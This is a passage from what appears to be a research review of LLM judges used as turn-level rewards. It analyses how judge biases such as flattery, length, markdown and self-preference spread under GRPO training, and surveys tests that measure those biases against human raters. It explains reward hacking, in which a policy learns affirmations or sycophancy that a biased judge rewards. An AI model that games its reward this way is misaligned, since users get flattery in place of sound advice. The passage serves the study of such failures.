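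Shapira and colleagues also derive how fast a habit spreads at first. If *p* is the share of replies that show it, then under light training the share changes by about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the difference in average reward between replies with and without the habit. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when half the replies show the habit, and about 13 times smaller when only 2% do. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few replies lack it. A short training run may end before the bias becomes visible.

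The bracket contains the total reward, including real quality, so a biased judge doesn't always produce a biased policy. If affirmations tend to displace useful advice and make replies 0.1 worse on average, that loss cancels a bonus of 0.1 from the judge and the habit doesn't spread. Under heavier training, the exponential gives most weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few affirming replies with exceptional scores can spread the habit even if affirming replies score lower on average.

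These theorems assume a fixed reward and a policy that can adopt any distribution of replies. They concern sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as endorsing a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any habit. The prompt can be a whole dialogue history, so the results apply to the choice of a single next turn.

Bias and quality both raise the judge's score, so the score alone doesn't explain why bias should grow faster. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that surface features are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning. The judge's score and real quality tend to rise together early in training and diverge later. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis,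 but GRPO's sampling gives it some support. If 10% of replies open with an affirmation, 57% of groups of eight replies contain at least one. If the policy finds a much better answer once in 10,000 attempts, only one group in 1,250 contains it, and GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the policy never writes.

### Scores for many turns

Turn-level training can also enlarge a preference before GRPO is applied, when the training program rescales the judge's scores. Suppose a judge gives the four turns of a conversation scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.80, and the program rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. If the judge had added 0.03 to the second turn for opening with an affirmation, that turn would have scored 0.75, higher than the third, and its rescaled score would have been 0.5. Rescaling would have increased the bonus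 from 0.03 to 0.3.

The smaller the range of the original scores, the larger the effect. If the scores had run from 0.1 to 0.9, the same bonus would have added less than 0.04 after rescaling. A bonus can also change the rewards of turns that didn't receive it. If the fourth turn gets the extra 0.03, the second turn's reward falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and the third's from 0.4 to 0.31.

Sotopia-RL may rescale its labels in this way. Its importance ratings are whole numbers, so they can't include a bonus of 0.03. But if every turn in a conversation is rated 2 or 3, rescaling stretches that one-point gap, the smallest possible, to the full range of the scale.

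Scoring every turn also gives the policy more chances to receive a bonus. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 for an affirming tone and its scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it scores a whole conversation once, the bonus is a third of the noise. If it scores ten turns and the program adds up the scores, a policy that affirms every time receives a total bonus of 1.0. The combined standard deviation of ten independent errors is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so the bonus is slightly larger than the noise. Averaging the ten scores gives the same ratio.

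Ten scores also make it easier to detect that one policy gives better advice than another, which is the reason for using them. Scoring every turn helps the policy learn faster whatever the judge can detect in a single turn, good or bad. It helps less with qualities that only show later, such as the value of asking how warm the kitchen is, so training can still favour surface features. If the judge's errors are correlated, for instance because it misreads the user's goal in the same way at every turn, adding up the scores doesn't average them out.

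In real systems, a judge that sees the earlier turns may give a smaller bonus for the tenth "Great question!", as a person would. Developers can also cap the total bonus, as Tan and colleagues did for their retail agent.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

If a judge likes long replies, an obvious remedy is to subtract something for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift the policy towards another feature, which they call *reward bias substitution*. In their simplest model, the judge's score is a weighted sum of a reply's length, a second feature such as sycophancy, and real quality. Its weight on length is *a* and its weight on sycophancy is *b*. Length and sycophancy have a correlation of ρ among the starting policy's replies, and sycophancy is unrelated to quality. Training then changes average sycophancy, measured in standard deviations, by

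$$\frac{b + \rho a}{\beta} \ \text{ before the correction, and } \ \frac{b}{\beta} \ \text{ after it}$$

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2, β = 1 and ρ = −0.3, training without the correction lowers sycophancy by 0.1, because the judge rewards length and longer replies tend to be less sycophantic. Once the correction removes the reward for length, training raises sycophancy by 0.2. If ρ were positive, the correction would reduce both sycophancy and length.

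In Lamparth and colleagues' formula, the correction changes sycophancy by −ρ*a*/β. This term doesn't contain *b*, so sycophancy would change even if the judge neither rewarded nor penalised it. The change depends on the two features occurring together in the policy's own replies. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another, which doesn't quite match their formula.

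They also prove that the usual tests can't detect the problem. They construct four starting policies that, with the same reward, correction and test data, lead to different results: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution, and a plain loss of quality. No score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish these results, even with access to the true quality of each reply. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction, provided they measure the features that changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

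The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on standalone prompts, using a scalar reward model and three strengths of length penalty. Each setting had four runs. Before training, the model wrote 192 tokens per reply. On trivia questions, it got 56% right and rated its confidence in its answers at 0.81 on average.

| | No penalty | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
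| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strong penalty made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without a penalty changed neither figure much, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, the rise in confidence is small, and the size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain (the 95% interval for the strong penalty is 29% to 52%). Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter replies contain less hedging, which reward models tend to penalise, but they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change or check whether the trained model had begun to refuse more questions.

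The last row of the table shows no consistent shift towards sycophancy, although there was some reason to expect one. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could in principle favour them. The experiment supports substitution from length to confidence, but the only evidence so far for substitution from length to sycophancy is this correlation.

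The theory fits some turn-level training schemes better than others. It assumes that prompts come from a fixed source and that each gets one reply. Sotopia-RL's last step matches this closely, since no one responds to the policy's candidate replies. The match is worse when the policy holds whole conversations, because each reply changes the later prompts. For example, flattery may make a user friendlier, and a judge that favors friendly exchanges would then reward the flattery again a turn later. The theory also requires a reward that depends only on the prompt and the reply. This allows for generative judges that score against a rubric, but not for rescaling across a conversation, which makes a turn's reward depend on the other turns. The simple formulas assume that features combine linearly and that training has run to completion, which real training only approximates.

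The bonuses of 0.1 and 0.03 in these examples are invented. We can't learn from theory which biases real judges have, how large they are, or whether people share them. Nor can we learn from it how much candidate replies vary in quality, which largely determines whether a given bonus dominates an update or has only a small effect on it.

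## Controlled tests of judges before any training

Controlled tests measure the size of real judges' biases by changing one feature of a reply at a time. They need no training run, so it is practical to test many judges and many features.

### One change at a time

A typical pair from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a study from October 2026, answers a word problem in which a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs a dollar less than the magazine. Both answers correctly price the pen at $1, but one is written in plain sentences and the other in rambling slang, and the judge prefers the plain one. A language model then rewrites the plain answer in an angry tone without changing its result, and the judge compares the pair again. If the judge now picks the slang answer, either the tone caused the switch or the verdict was unstable to begin with.

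To separate the two, the researchers also send the original pair twice. The consistency rate CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees an identical prompt again. The robustness rate RR is the share that stay the same after the edit. The difference is the effect of the edit beyond chance:

$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts on identical prompts but only 80% after the edit, the excess rate of changed verdicts is 17 percentage points.

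The study gave seven LLM judges tests adapted from CALM, a benchmark of twelve types of judge bias. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for the five from 2026. The newer judges penalised padding, which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. They reacted to emotional tone and made-up citations at least as strongly as the 2024 judges did.

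If researchers pad only the worse of two answers, a judge that penalises padding will look robust, or even accurate. The clearest figures on this effect come from typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. The typical model penalised made-up citations, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer carried one and fell to 41% when the better answer did.

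Because these models return probabilities, the tests can also detect changes that leave the verdict the same. In four of the tests, including the one for tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts without the verdict flipping. Verdicts flipped about as often. These shifts would not affect a leaderboard that counts wins, but they would change the reward in a training program that uses the probability as its reward.

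### Padding and completeness

A judge that prefers longer answers may be rewarding padding or completeness. Testers can control for length by matching it. For part of CALM's data, a model wrote a clear answer and a muddled one of about equal length, so length can't explain a preference between them. Measuring a preference for length itself requires pairs that differ in length, and the tester must know what the extra words contribute.

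*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) built two sets of this kind. For 50 *expansion* pairs, a model lengthened a short answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. For 25 *truncation* pairs, a program cut a thorough answer at the end of a sentence, from 485 words to 182. A judge that rewards only length will choose the longer answer in both sets. One that rewards content will choose it only in the truncation pairs, and one that responds to neither will choose at random.

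Soumik scores each bias as the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share for the other answer:

$$b = P(\text{prefers answer with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the other answer})$$

If a judge chooses the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10 and calls 10 a tie, *b* is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The same formula measures style bias, using 50 answers that appear both as plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type. The judge sees each of these pairs in both orders. These are the results for five judges, most of them current in 2025, with a plain prompt:

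| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter, with filler | Complete answer chosen over truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Position bias, measured with two identical answers, was at most 0.04 for every judge.

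Length bias was positive for some judges and negative for others, but the negative values may be chance. With 50 pairs, the sampling error is up to about 0.28 in either direction, so only Gemini Pro and Llama show a clear preference for filler. Even Gemini Pro doesn't respond to length alone. The longer answer was about 2.7 times the length of the shorter one in both sets, but Gemini Pro chose the complete answer every time and the padded answer only 70% of the time (a score of +0.40, without ties). In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length.

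Style bias was larger and more consistent, and it depended on the subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference between the two formats in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). A conversation about a friend's illness is probably closer to creative writing than to mathematics, so the averages in the table may overstate the bias in some dialogues.

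Two annotators, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs to check whether people also prefer markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, which suggests that the formatting made little difference to them. Two people are too few to represent human preferences well, but the sampling error of about 13 points is far too small to explain the gap between them and the Gemini models.

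### Better prompts, better agreement

Soumik tested nine prompting strategies, including a plain prompt. They include a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict (*chain of thought*), and a swap, which presents the two answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Another strategy takes a majority vote over three runs, and another combines the rubric, the reasoning and the swap. Soumik measured how often each judge's verdict matched the human verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

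| Judge | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Five gains were significant when tested individually: the combined strategy for Claude, Flash and Llama, chain of thought for Claude, and the swap for Flash (up 4.7 points). With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by luck, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The paper gives the number of gains that remained significant as three in some places and two in others, depending on the test used. The combined strategy remained significant for Claude and Flash under both tests. Chain of thought for Claude remained significant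 in a regression covering all the strategies at once (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler test of paired verdicts (p = 0.004).

Part of the improvement may have little to do with bias. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while Flash called 4% a tie with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined one. More ties alone could raise its agreement. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, the swap lowered agreement for all five judges, and the drop remained significant after correction for three of them. The combined strategy lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Chain of thought did better, raising Claude's from 74% to 87%.

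Chain of thought reduced the style bias of Gemini Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude from 0.68 to 0.49, while the combined strategy left it almost unchanged in both. The combined strategy also raised the score for filler from −0.04 to +0.28 in GPT-4o, from −0.12 to +0.14 in Claude and from +0.44 to +0.56 in Llama. With this strategy, Claude and Llama agreed with people more often but also favoured filler more. A developer who chose a judge prompt by its agreement rate could end up with a reward that favours longer replies.

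### A judge's earlier verdicts

These tests use isolated answers or, in MT-Bench, at most two exchanges. A judge that scores the turns of a longer conversation one by one in a single chat also has its own earlier verdicts in its context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested whether such a history affects later verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items: whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a fresh chat or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions, whose answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models answered ten times in each condition.

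The most common answer differed from the one in a fresh chat in 15% of cases. Mostly negative histories moved the rate of "no" answers by 11 points on average, mostly positive ones moved the rate of "yes" answers by 5, and even balanced histories moved the answers by 10. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where a model had been inconsistent in a fresh chat as on the rest. A GRPO group of similar replies is likely to contain many of these close calls.

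Fifty earlier questions had the same effect as five. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so the shift may begin with the first verdict. A follow-up experiment measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with "yes". But for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, this probability rose further between five and fifty questions.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Temkit concludes that history shifts models towards "no" and that negative histories have a stronger effect than positive ones. But by the paper's formula, the negative sign of the result for negative histories would mean a shift away from "no". In the follow-up, positive and negative histories both raised the probability of "yes" for code review in both models Temkit tested.

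A judge that scores a conversation in a running chat may apply a different standard to later turns than to the opening one. If the order is random, as it could be for several candidates for the same turn, the effect is mostly noise. But the turns of a conversation have a fixed order, so the effect could become a systematic bias for or against later turns. Temkit's remedy is to judge every item in a fresh context. For dialogue, this would mean showing the judge the transcript again for each turn, without its earlier scores. However, Temkit's items were unrelated to one another, and the size of the effect for consecutive turns of one conversation remains unknown.

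### Self-preference in longer conversations

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) tested for self-preference in medical consultations. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, played the doctor in 200 scenarios, with a model from another company as the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four per speaker. The same eight models then acted as judges and ranked all eight consultations for each scenario without knowing which model had written them. They did this four times, with the first two, four, six and eight turns visible.

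The obvious measure is how often a judge ranks its own model's consultation above a competitor's. But a high win rate may mean only that the model is a good doctor. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare the rank that a judge gives its own model's text with the average rank that the other seven judges give the same text:

$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\text{other judges}} r_{\text{other}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

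If the other judges rank a consultation fourth on average and its own judge ranks it second, the bias is +2. Text quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text.

| | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B: own win rate | 72.6% | 53.9% | 43.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B: rank bias | +0.62 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5: own win rate | 51.6% | 60.9% | 72.9% | 88.4% |
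| Claude Opus 5: rank bias | +0.10 | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.47 |
| All eight judges: rank bias | +0.57 | +0.53 | +0.62 | +0.61 |

At eight turns, Qwen's judge still placed Qwen's own consultations higher than the other judges did. Win rate alone would make Qwen seem to favour itself at two turns and be hard on itself at eight, because its consultations fell from first to last in the panel's ranking. Averaged over all eight judges, self-preference showed no clear trend with length.

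On 620 single questions from clinicians, the bias was twice as large, at +1.22 places out of a possible seven. It hardly changed when the judges had no rubric, and it shrank by only 0.09 when they could see which model had written each answer. The judges appear to respond to something in the text, such as style or the choice of evidence, rather than to the model's name.

Rank bias is hard to compare between models whose answers start at different ranks. The published averages imply that the other judges ranked Opus's answers to the single questions second on average, so Opus as judge could raise them by only about one place. Its bias of +0.97 is close to that maximum, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, with a bias of +2.94, had more room to raise its own answers. Rank bias also compares each judge only with other models, so a preference that all eight judges share would not show up. Physicians have not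 finished reviewing the answers.

If a judge gave the same bonus to everything a policy writes, the bonus would cancel out under GRPO. The risk is that some candidates resemble the judge's own writing more than others. A policy that starts by imitating the judge's dialogues, as Sotopia-RL's policy did with GPT-4o's dialogues, may be especially likely to produce such candidates.

### Finding the bad turn

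*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested whether judges that score a whole conversation notice a single unsafe turn. It took 100 harmless spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and used GPT-4o to make one turn unsafe, for example by adding a threat. Repeating this for every turn, eight categories of harm and five levels of severity produced 24,000 dialogues. The judges, most of them models that process audio, scored the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. Human listeners checked 100 of the edited dialogues and recognised 97% as unsafe, although they also flagged 15% of the harmless ones.

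Ivry and Watanabe define sensitivity as the average drop in the safety score at whichever severity level a judge detects least well. They then compare sensitivity when the unsafe turn comes last with sensitivity when it comes first. The text-only judge Llama 3.1 8B had the highest sensitivity in the main comparison, 0.46, but moving the unsafe turn from first to last changed it by 0.31 on average. Qwen2-Audio, reading transcripts only, was half as sensitive (0.23) but hardly affected by position (0.03). Adding the audio left its sensitivity unchanged but increased the effect of position to 0.29. These position effects are averages of absolute changes, so they don't show whether the judges missed more problems at the start or at the end.

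Unlike a preference for the first of two answers, this kind of position effect remains when the order is randomised. If a judge pays less attention to some part of a conversation, it penalises the policy less for mistakes there. Ivry and Watanabe suggest scoring turns separately where stability matters, although this can miss problems that depend on context.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can find and identify such problems. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same documents, one of which contains a single flawed reply. Most of the seven kinds of flaw appear only over several turns or depend on what the user asked, such as contradicting an earlier statement, forgetting an instruction or answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, and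 gets credit only if all three are correct. For a five-turn conversation, a random guess would be right one time in 70, compared with one in two if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

Tang and colleagues generate the good and flawed conversations separately, because a judge could spot an edited turn by comparing the texts. They put the assistant under the same pressure in each. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asks something that the documents don't cover, and the assistant admits that it can't tell. A second model checks that the flaw is in the intended turn and that the documents support every other claim.

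The 21 judges that Tang and colleagues tested differed widely, and some open models ranked above leading commercial ones. Weaker judges tended to report the same kind of flaw whatever was wrong. Such a judge could still earn a respectable agreement rate by picking the better conversation, but its turn scores would reward and punish the wrong replies. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did not make it as good as the best judges at its cost.

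### Many rules at once

Turn-level judges often score against several criteria at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts on a rule presented alone with their verdicts on the same rule in a longer list in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They used 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published model specification and 500 user-assistant exchanges.

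In one exchange, a user asks whether a ten-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep, and the assistant recommends trying it for a few weeks. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation. Given all 57 rules, including that one, it found none. Breaking any one rule breaks the set, so a consistent judge's verdict on the set, *Y<sub>C</sub>*, should equal its most severe verdict on a single rule:

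$$Y_C(s) = \max_{i} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

For six judges, this failed in about 10 to 30% of exchanges with two rules and in 40 to 80% with all 57.

We would expect some of the increase with the number of rules from noise alone. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its separate checks, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of exchanges. But noise doesn't explain why between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate inside the full list, nearly always a lower one. The judges' overall verdicts matched the single-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so the fault lies in how they apply each rule when it is listed with others, not in how they combine the results.

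Some of the largest shifts affected style rules, including "Be concise and conversational". Adding such a rule to a long rubric may therefore do less to keep replies short than a test of the rule alone would suggest. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. It is unclear which of the two verdicts is right, because Liao and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison. A judge that sees a single rule may be looking too hard for violations.

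### Do the written reasons match the verdict?

A generative reward model explains its scores, but a developer can detect a bias by reading the explanations only if the reasons given are the ones that produced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with summaries of documents. A model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same text, and five small open judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) compared them. The summaries stayed the same, but their labels named the true source, named the wrong one, carried a meaningless badge or were left out.

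Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations from two of the five judges often leaned towards the description that the label suggested. This happened in about 43% of such explanations with Mistral-7B and 25 to 35% with Llama-3.1-8B, but in 10% or fewer with the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed almost completely when labels appeared, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to accept because, under their formula, it would mean that the two explanations had nearly opposite meanings, which is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries.

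The paper also tests judges on a summary padded with redundant text. With a plain prompt, 30–55% of the explanations matched the cue, for example by praising detail. When the prompt told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, the share rose to 48–70%. The list of criteria apparently gave the judges more ways to justify a preference for length. The paper covers only small models and summaries and gives no confidence intervals, but its results are reason enough not to treat a sensible explanation as proof of an unbiased score. Editing the reply and checking whether the score changes is a more direct test of bias.

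With the plain prompt, the judges also almost never returned a tie, even though the two summaries were paraphrases of each other and the prompt allowed ties. In GRPO, such a judge would give equivalent replies different rewards.

### What edited pairs can miss

An edit meant to change one feature often changes others. In the tone tests, some rewrites flipped the verdicts of almost every LLM judge, while others flipped almost none, and differences between items accounted for about 90% of the variation. Some rewrites may also have made the answer less clear, and the judges would then have been partly right to mark it down. Some of the made-up citations were implausible, so a judge may be right to distrust them.

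If a researcher replaces one turn in a conversation and keeps the rest, the next speaker responds to something that is no longer there, and a judge may react to that mismatch instead of the edit. Separate conversations like those in RankJudge avoid this problem, but they differ from each other in more than one way.

A flaw found in a frozen judge may not matter in training. A policy can change the length, format and tone of its replies and add citations, but it normally can't change the order of the two candidates, their labels or the judge's earlier verdicts. Even a flaw that the policy could exploit has no effect if it never writes the kind of reply that triggers it. Tests can also miss flaws that do matter, because a policy that produces millions of replies may trigger a weakness that no one thought to test. Most of these experiments also record which of two answers wins, while turn-level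 training usually relies on a score for each reply, and a bias can be larger or smaller in scores than in comparisons.

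## Comparisons of judges with human raters

Studies in which people and LLM judges rate the same text report how closely the ratings match. The usual measures of agreement capture different things, and a judge can do well on most of them while giving one style higher scores than it deserves.

### What the agreement figures measure

*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with human raters' scores. Pearson's *r* uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's ρ uses only their order. Neither changes if the judge adds two points to every score, but the *mean offset*, the judge's average score minus the human average, rises by two.

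For verdicts such as pass or fail, the simplest measure is the share on which the judge and a person agree. But two raters who pass most replies will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that deal with several speakers at once, the judge and people agreed on 82.6% of pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge passed 60.2% and people passed 61.9%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 52.4% and kappa is 0.302/0.476, or 0.63. For rating scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

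A judge can have a bias that these figures don't show. For example, a policy might write two replies to each of four users, one plain and one that opens with an affirmation. People rate both replies to each user equally. The judge agrees with people about the plain replies but gives the affirming ones an extra point.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, both replies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
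| Judge, plain reply | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge, affirming reply | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Across the eight replies, the judge's scores correlate at 0.98 with people's. But the affirming reply gets the higher score every time, so GRPO with groups of two would give it an advantage of +1 and the plain reply −1. The correlation is high because replies to different users vary a lot in quality, whereas training compares only replies to the same user. The mean offset of half a point doesn't reveal the bias either, since a judge that added half a point to every score would have the same offset and do no harm. The bias appears only when we calculate the offset separately for each style, which gives 0 for plain replies and +1 for affirming ones.

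### Agreement among people

People also disagree with each other, so researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement among people. In *MSI-Bench*, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.56, and the judge agreed with people at 0.63. However, the annotators saw the judge's written evidence, which may have drawn them towards its verdicts. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had people and two LLM judges compare whole dialogues. The judges agreed with people at a kappa of 0.34 on average, and people agreed with each other at 0.19. People called a tie in 22% of ratings, while one judge did so for 7.4% of pairs and the other for 0.6%. In training, judges like these would often pick a winner where people see a tie.

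An LLM judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other and still be biased. Suppose a person's rating is the sum of true quality (variance 1) and personal noise (variance 1), and a judge's rating is the sum of true quality and a style bonus (variance 0.25). Two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, while the judge's ratings correlate with a person's at 1/√(2 × 1.25), or 0.63. All of the judge's error is bias, but it looks more reliable than a second person because it has no noise.

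Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which grades multi-turn spoken dialogue against written rubrics, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.87 with people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools over a whole dialogue, kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.53 for five aspects of dialogue quality. Turn-level rewards for conversation often depend on dialogue qualities of this kind.

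*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on each quality. GPT-4o and three trained annotators rated 70 whole dialogues between chatbots and simulated users in emotionally or ethically difficult situations. The first column below is the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the annotators' average. The second is an estimate of how well a fourth annotator would have done, calculated from the reported reliability of the first three.

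| Quality | GPT-4o | Fourth annotator (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

With 70 dialogues, the correlations could be off by up to about 0.2 in either direction. GPT-4o's ratings seem to match human ratings about as well as another person's would on empathy and tone, and probably less well on engagement and ethical guidance.

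### A pilot with ratings for every turn

Few studies compare judges with people turn by turn. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a pilot for EYT-Bench, a benchmark in which language models talk with simulated users for up to ten turns. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each turn on empathy, fit with the user's persona, and human-likeness. Five annotators rated 59 turns from ten dialogues by nine models.

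| | Empathy | Persona alignment | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r*, judge with human average | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Spearman's ρ, judge with human average | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Judge's mean offset (scale of 0 to 100) | +7.8 | +9.0 | +5.4 |
| Weighted kappa, judge with one person | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Weighted kappa, two people | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On all three qualities, the judge scored turns higher than the human raters did and agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. For persona alignment, the gap between *r* and ρ suggests that a few turns with extreme scores account for much of the Pearson correlation. The judge's scores were within one point of the human average on 93 to 95% of turns. But the scale only ran from 1 to 5, so a score with a half-point bonus for a particular style could easily stay within that margin.

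The judge was also more generous to some models than to others. It overrated Claude Sonnet 4.6 most, by 0.82 points, which Gong and colleagues attribute to a preference for its florid style of empathy. This is weak evidence, since there were fewer than seven turns per model on average. They also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescore 46 dialogues from the main benchmark. On a scale of 0 to 100, Sonnet's empathy score fell by 61 points and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 31. Gong and colleagues describe the difference between the judges as a global offset, which is hard to reconcile with such large shifts in opposite directions, although each figure comes from only about four dialogues.

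In the pilot, the judge rated empathy 0.18 points higher than people did in early turns and 0.50 points higher in late ones. That increase in the gap equals 6.4 points on a 100-point scale. In the full benchmark, the judge's empathy scores rose over the conversation for 16 of the 17 models, and the median rise was just under 10 points out of 100. If the pilot is typical, about two thirds of the apparent improvement comes from the judge becoming more lenient. This leniency would favour long conversations if the training program adds up turn scores.

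The pilot has serious weaknesses. Turns from the same dialogue aren't independent, so 59 turns from ten dialogues contain less information than 59 independent turns would. The annotators could see the judge's scores while rating. This probably moved their ratings closer to the judge's and to each other's, so the table may overstate both kinds of agreement and understate the offsets. Gemini 3.1 Pro also played the user and was one of the 17 models tested. As a conversation goes on, the judge reads more text by its own model, which might contribute to the leniency in late turns. The pilot can't test this because it never paired the judge with a different simulator.

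### Length

In *MTalk-Bench*, the most biased of the three judges had a length bias of 17.3%. Like Soumik's score, this is the share of choices for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one.

| Rater | Chose the longer reply (95% interval) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% (53.6–59.3) | +12.9 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7–60.6) | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2–59.0) | +14.2 |
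| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% (50.1–53.9) | +4.1 |

Two judges favoured length slightly more than people did, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Gemini differed most clearly, favouring long replies much less than people did, so it has a bias against length relative to these raters. It also agreed best with people overall. The study collected the human and LLM comparisons separately, so some of these differences may come from the pairs each rater saw.

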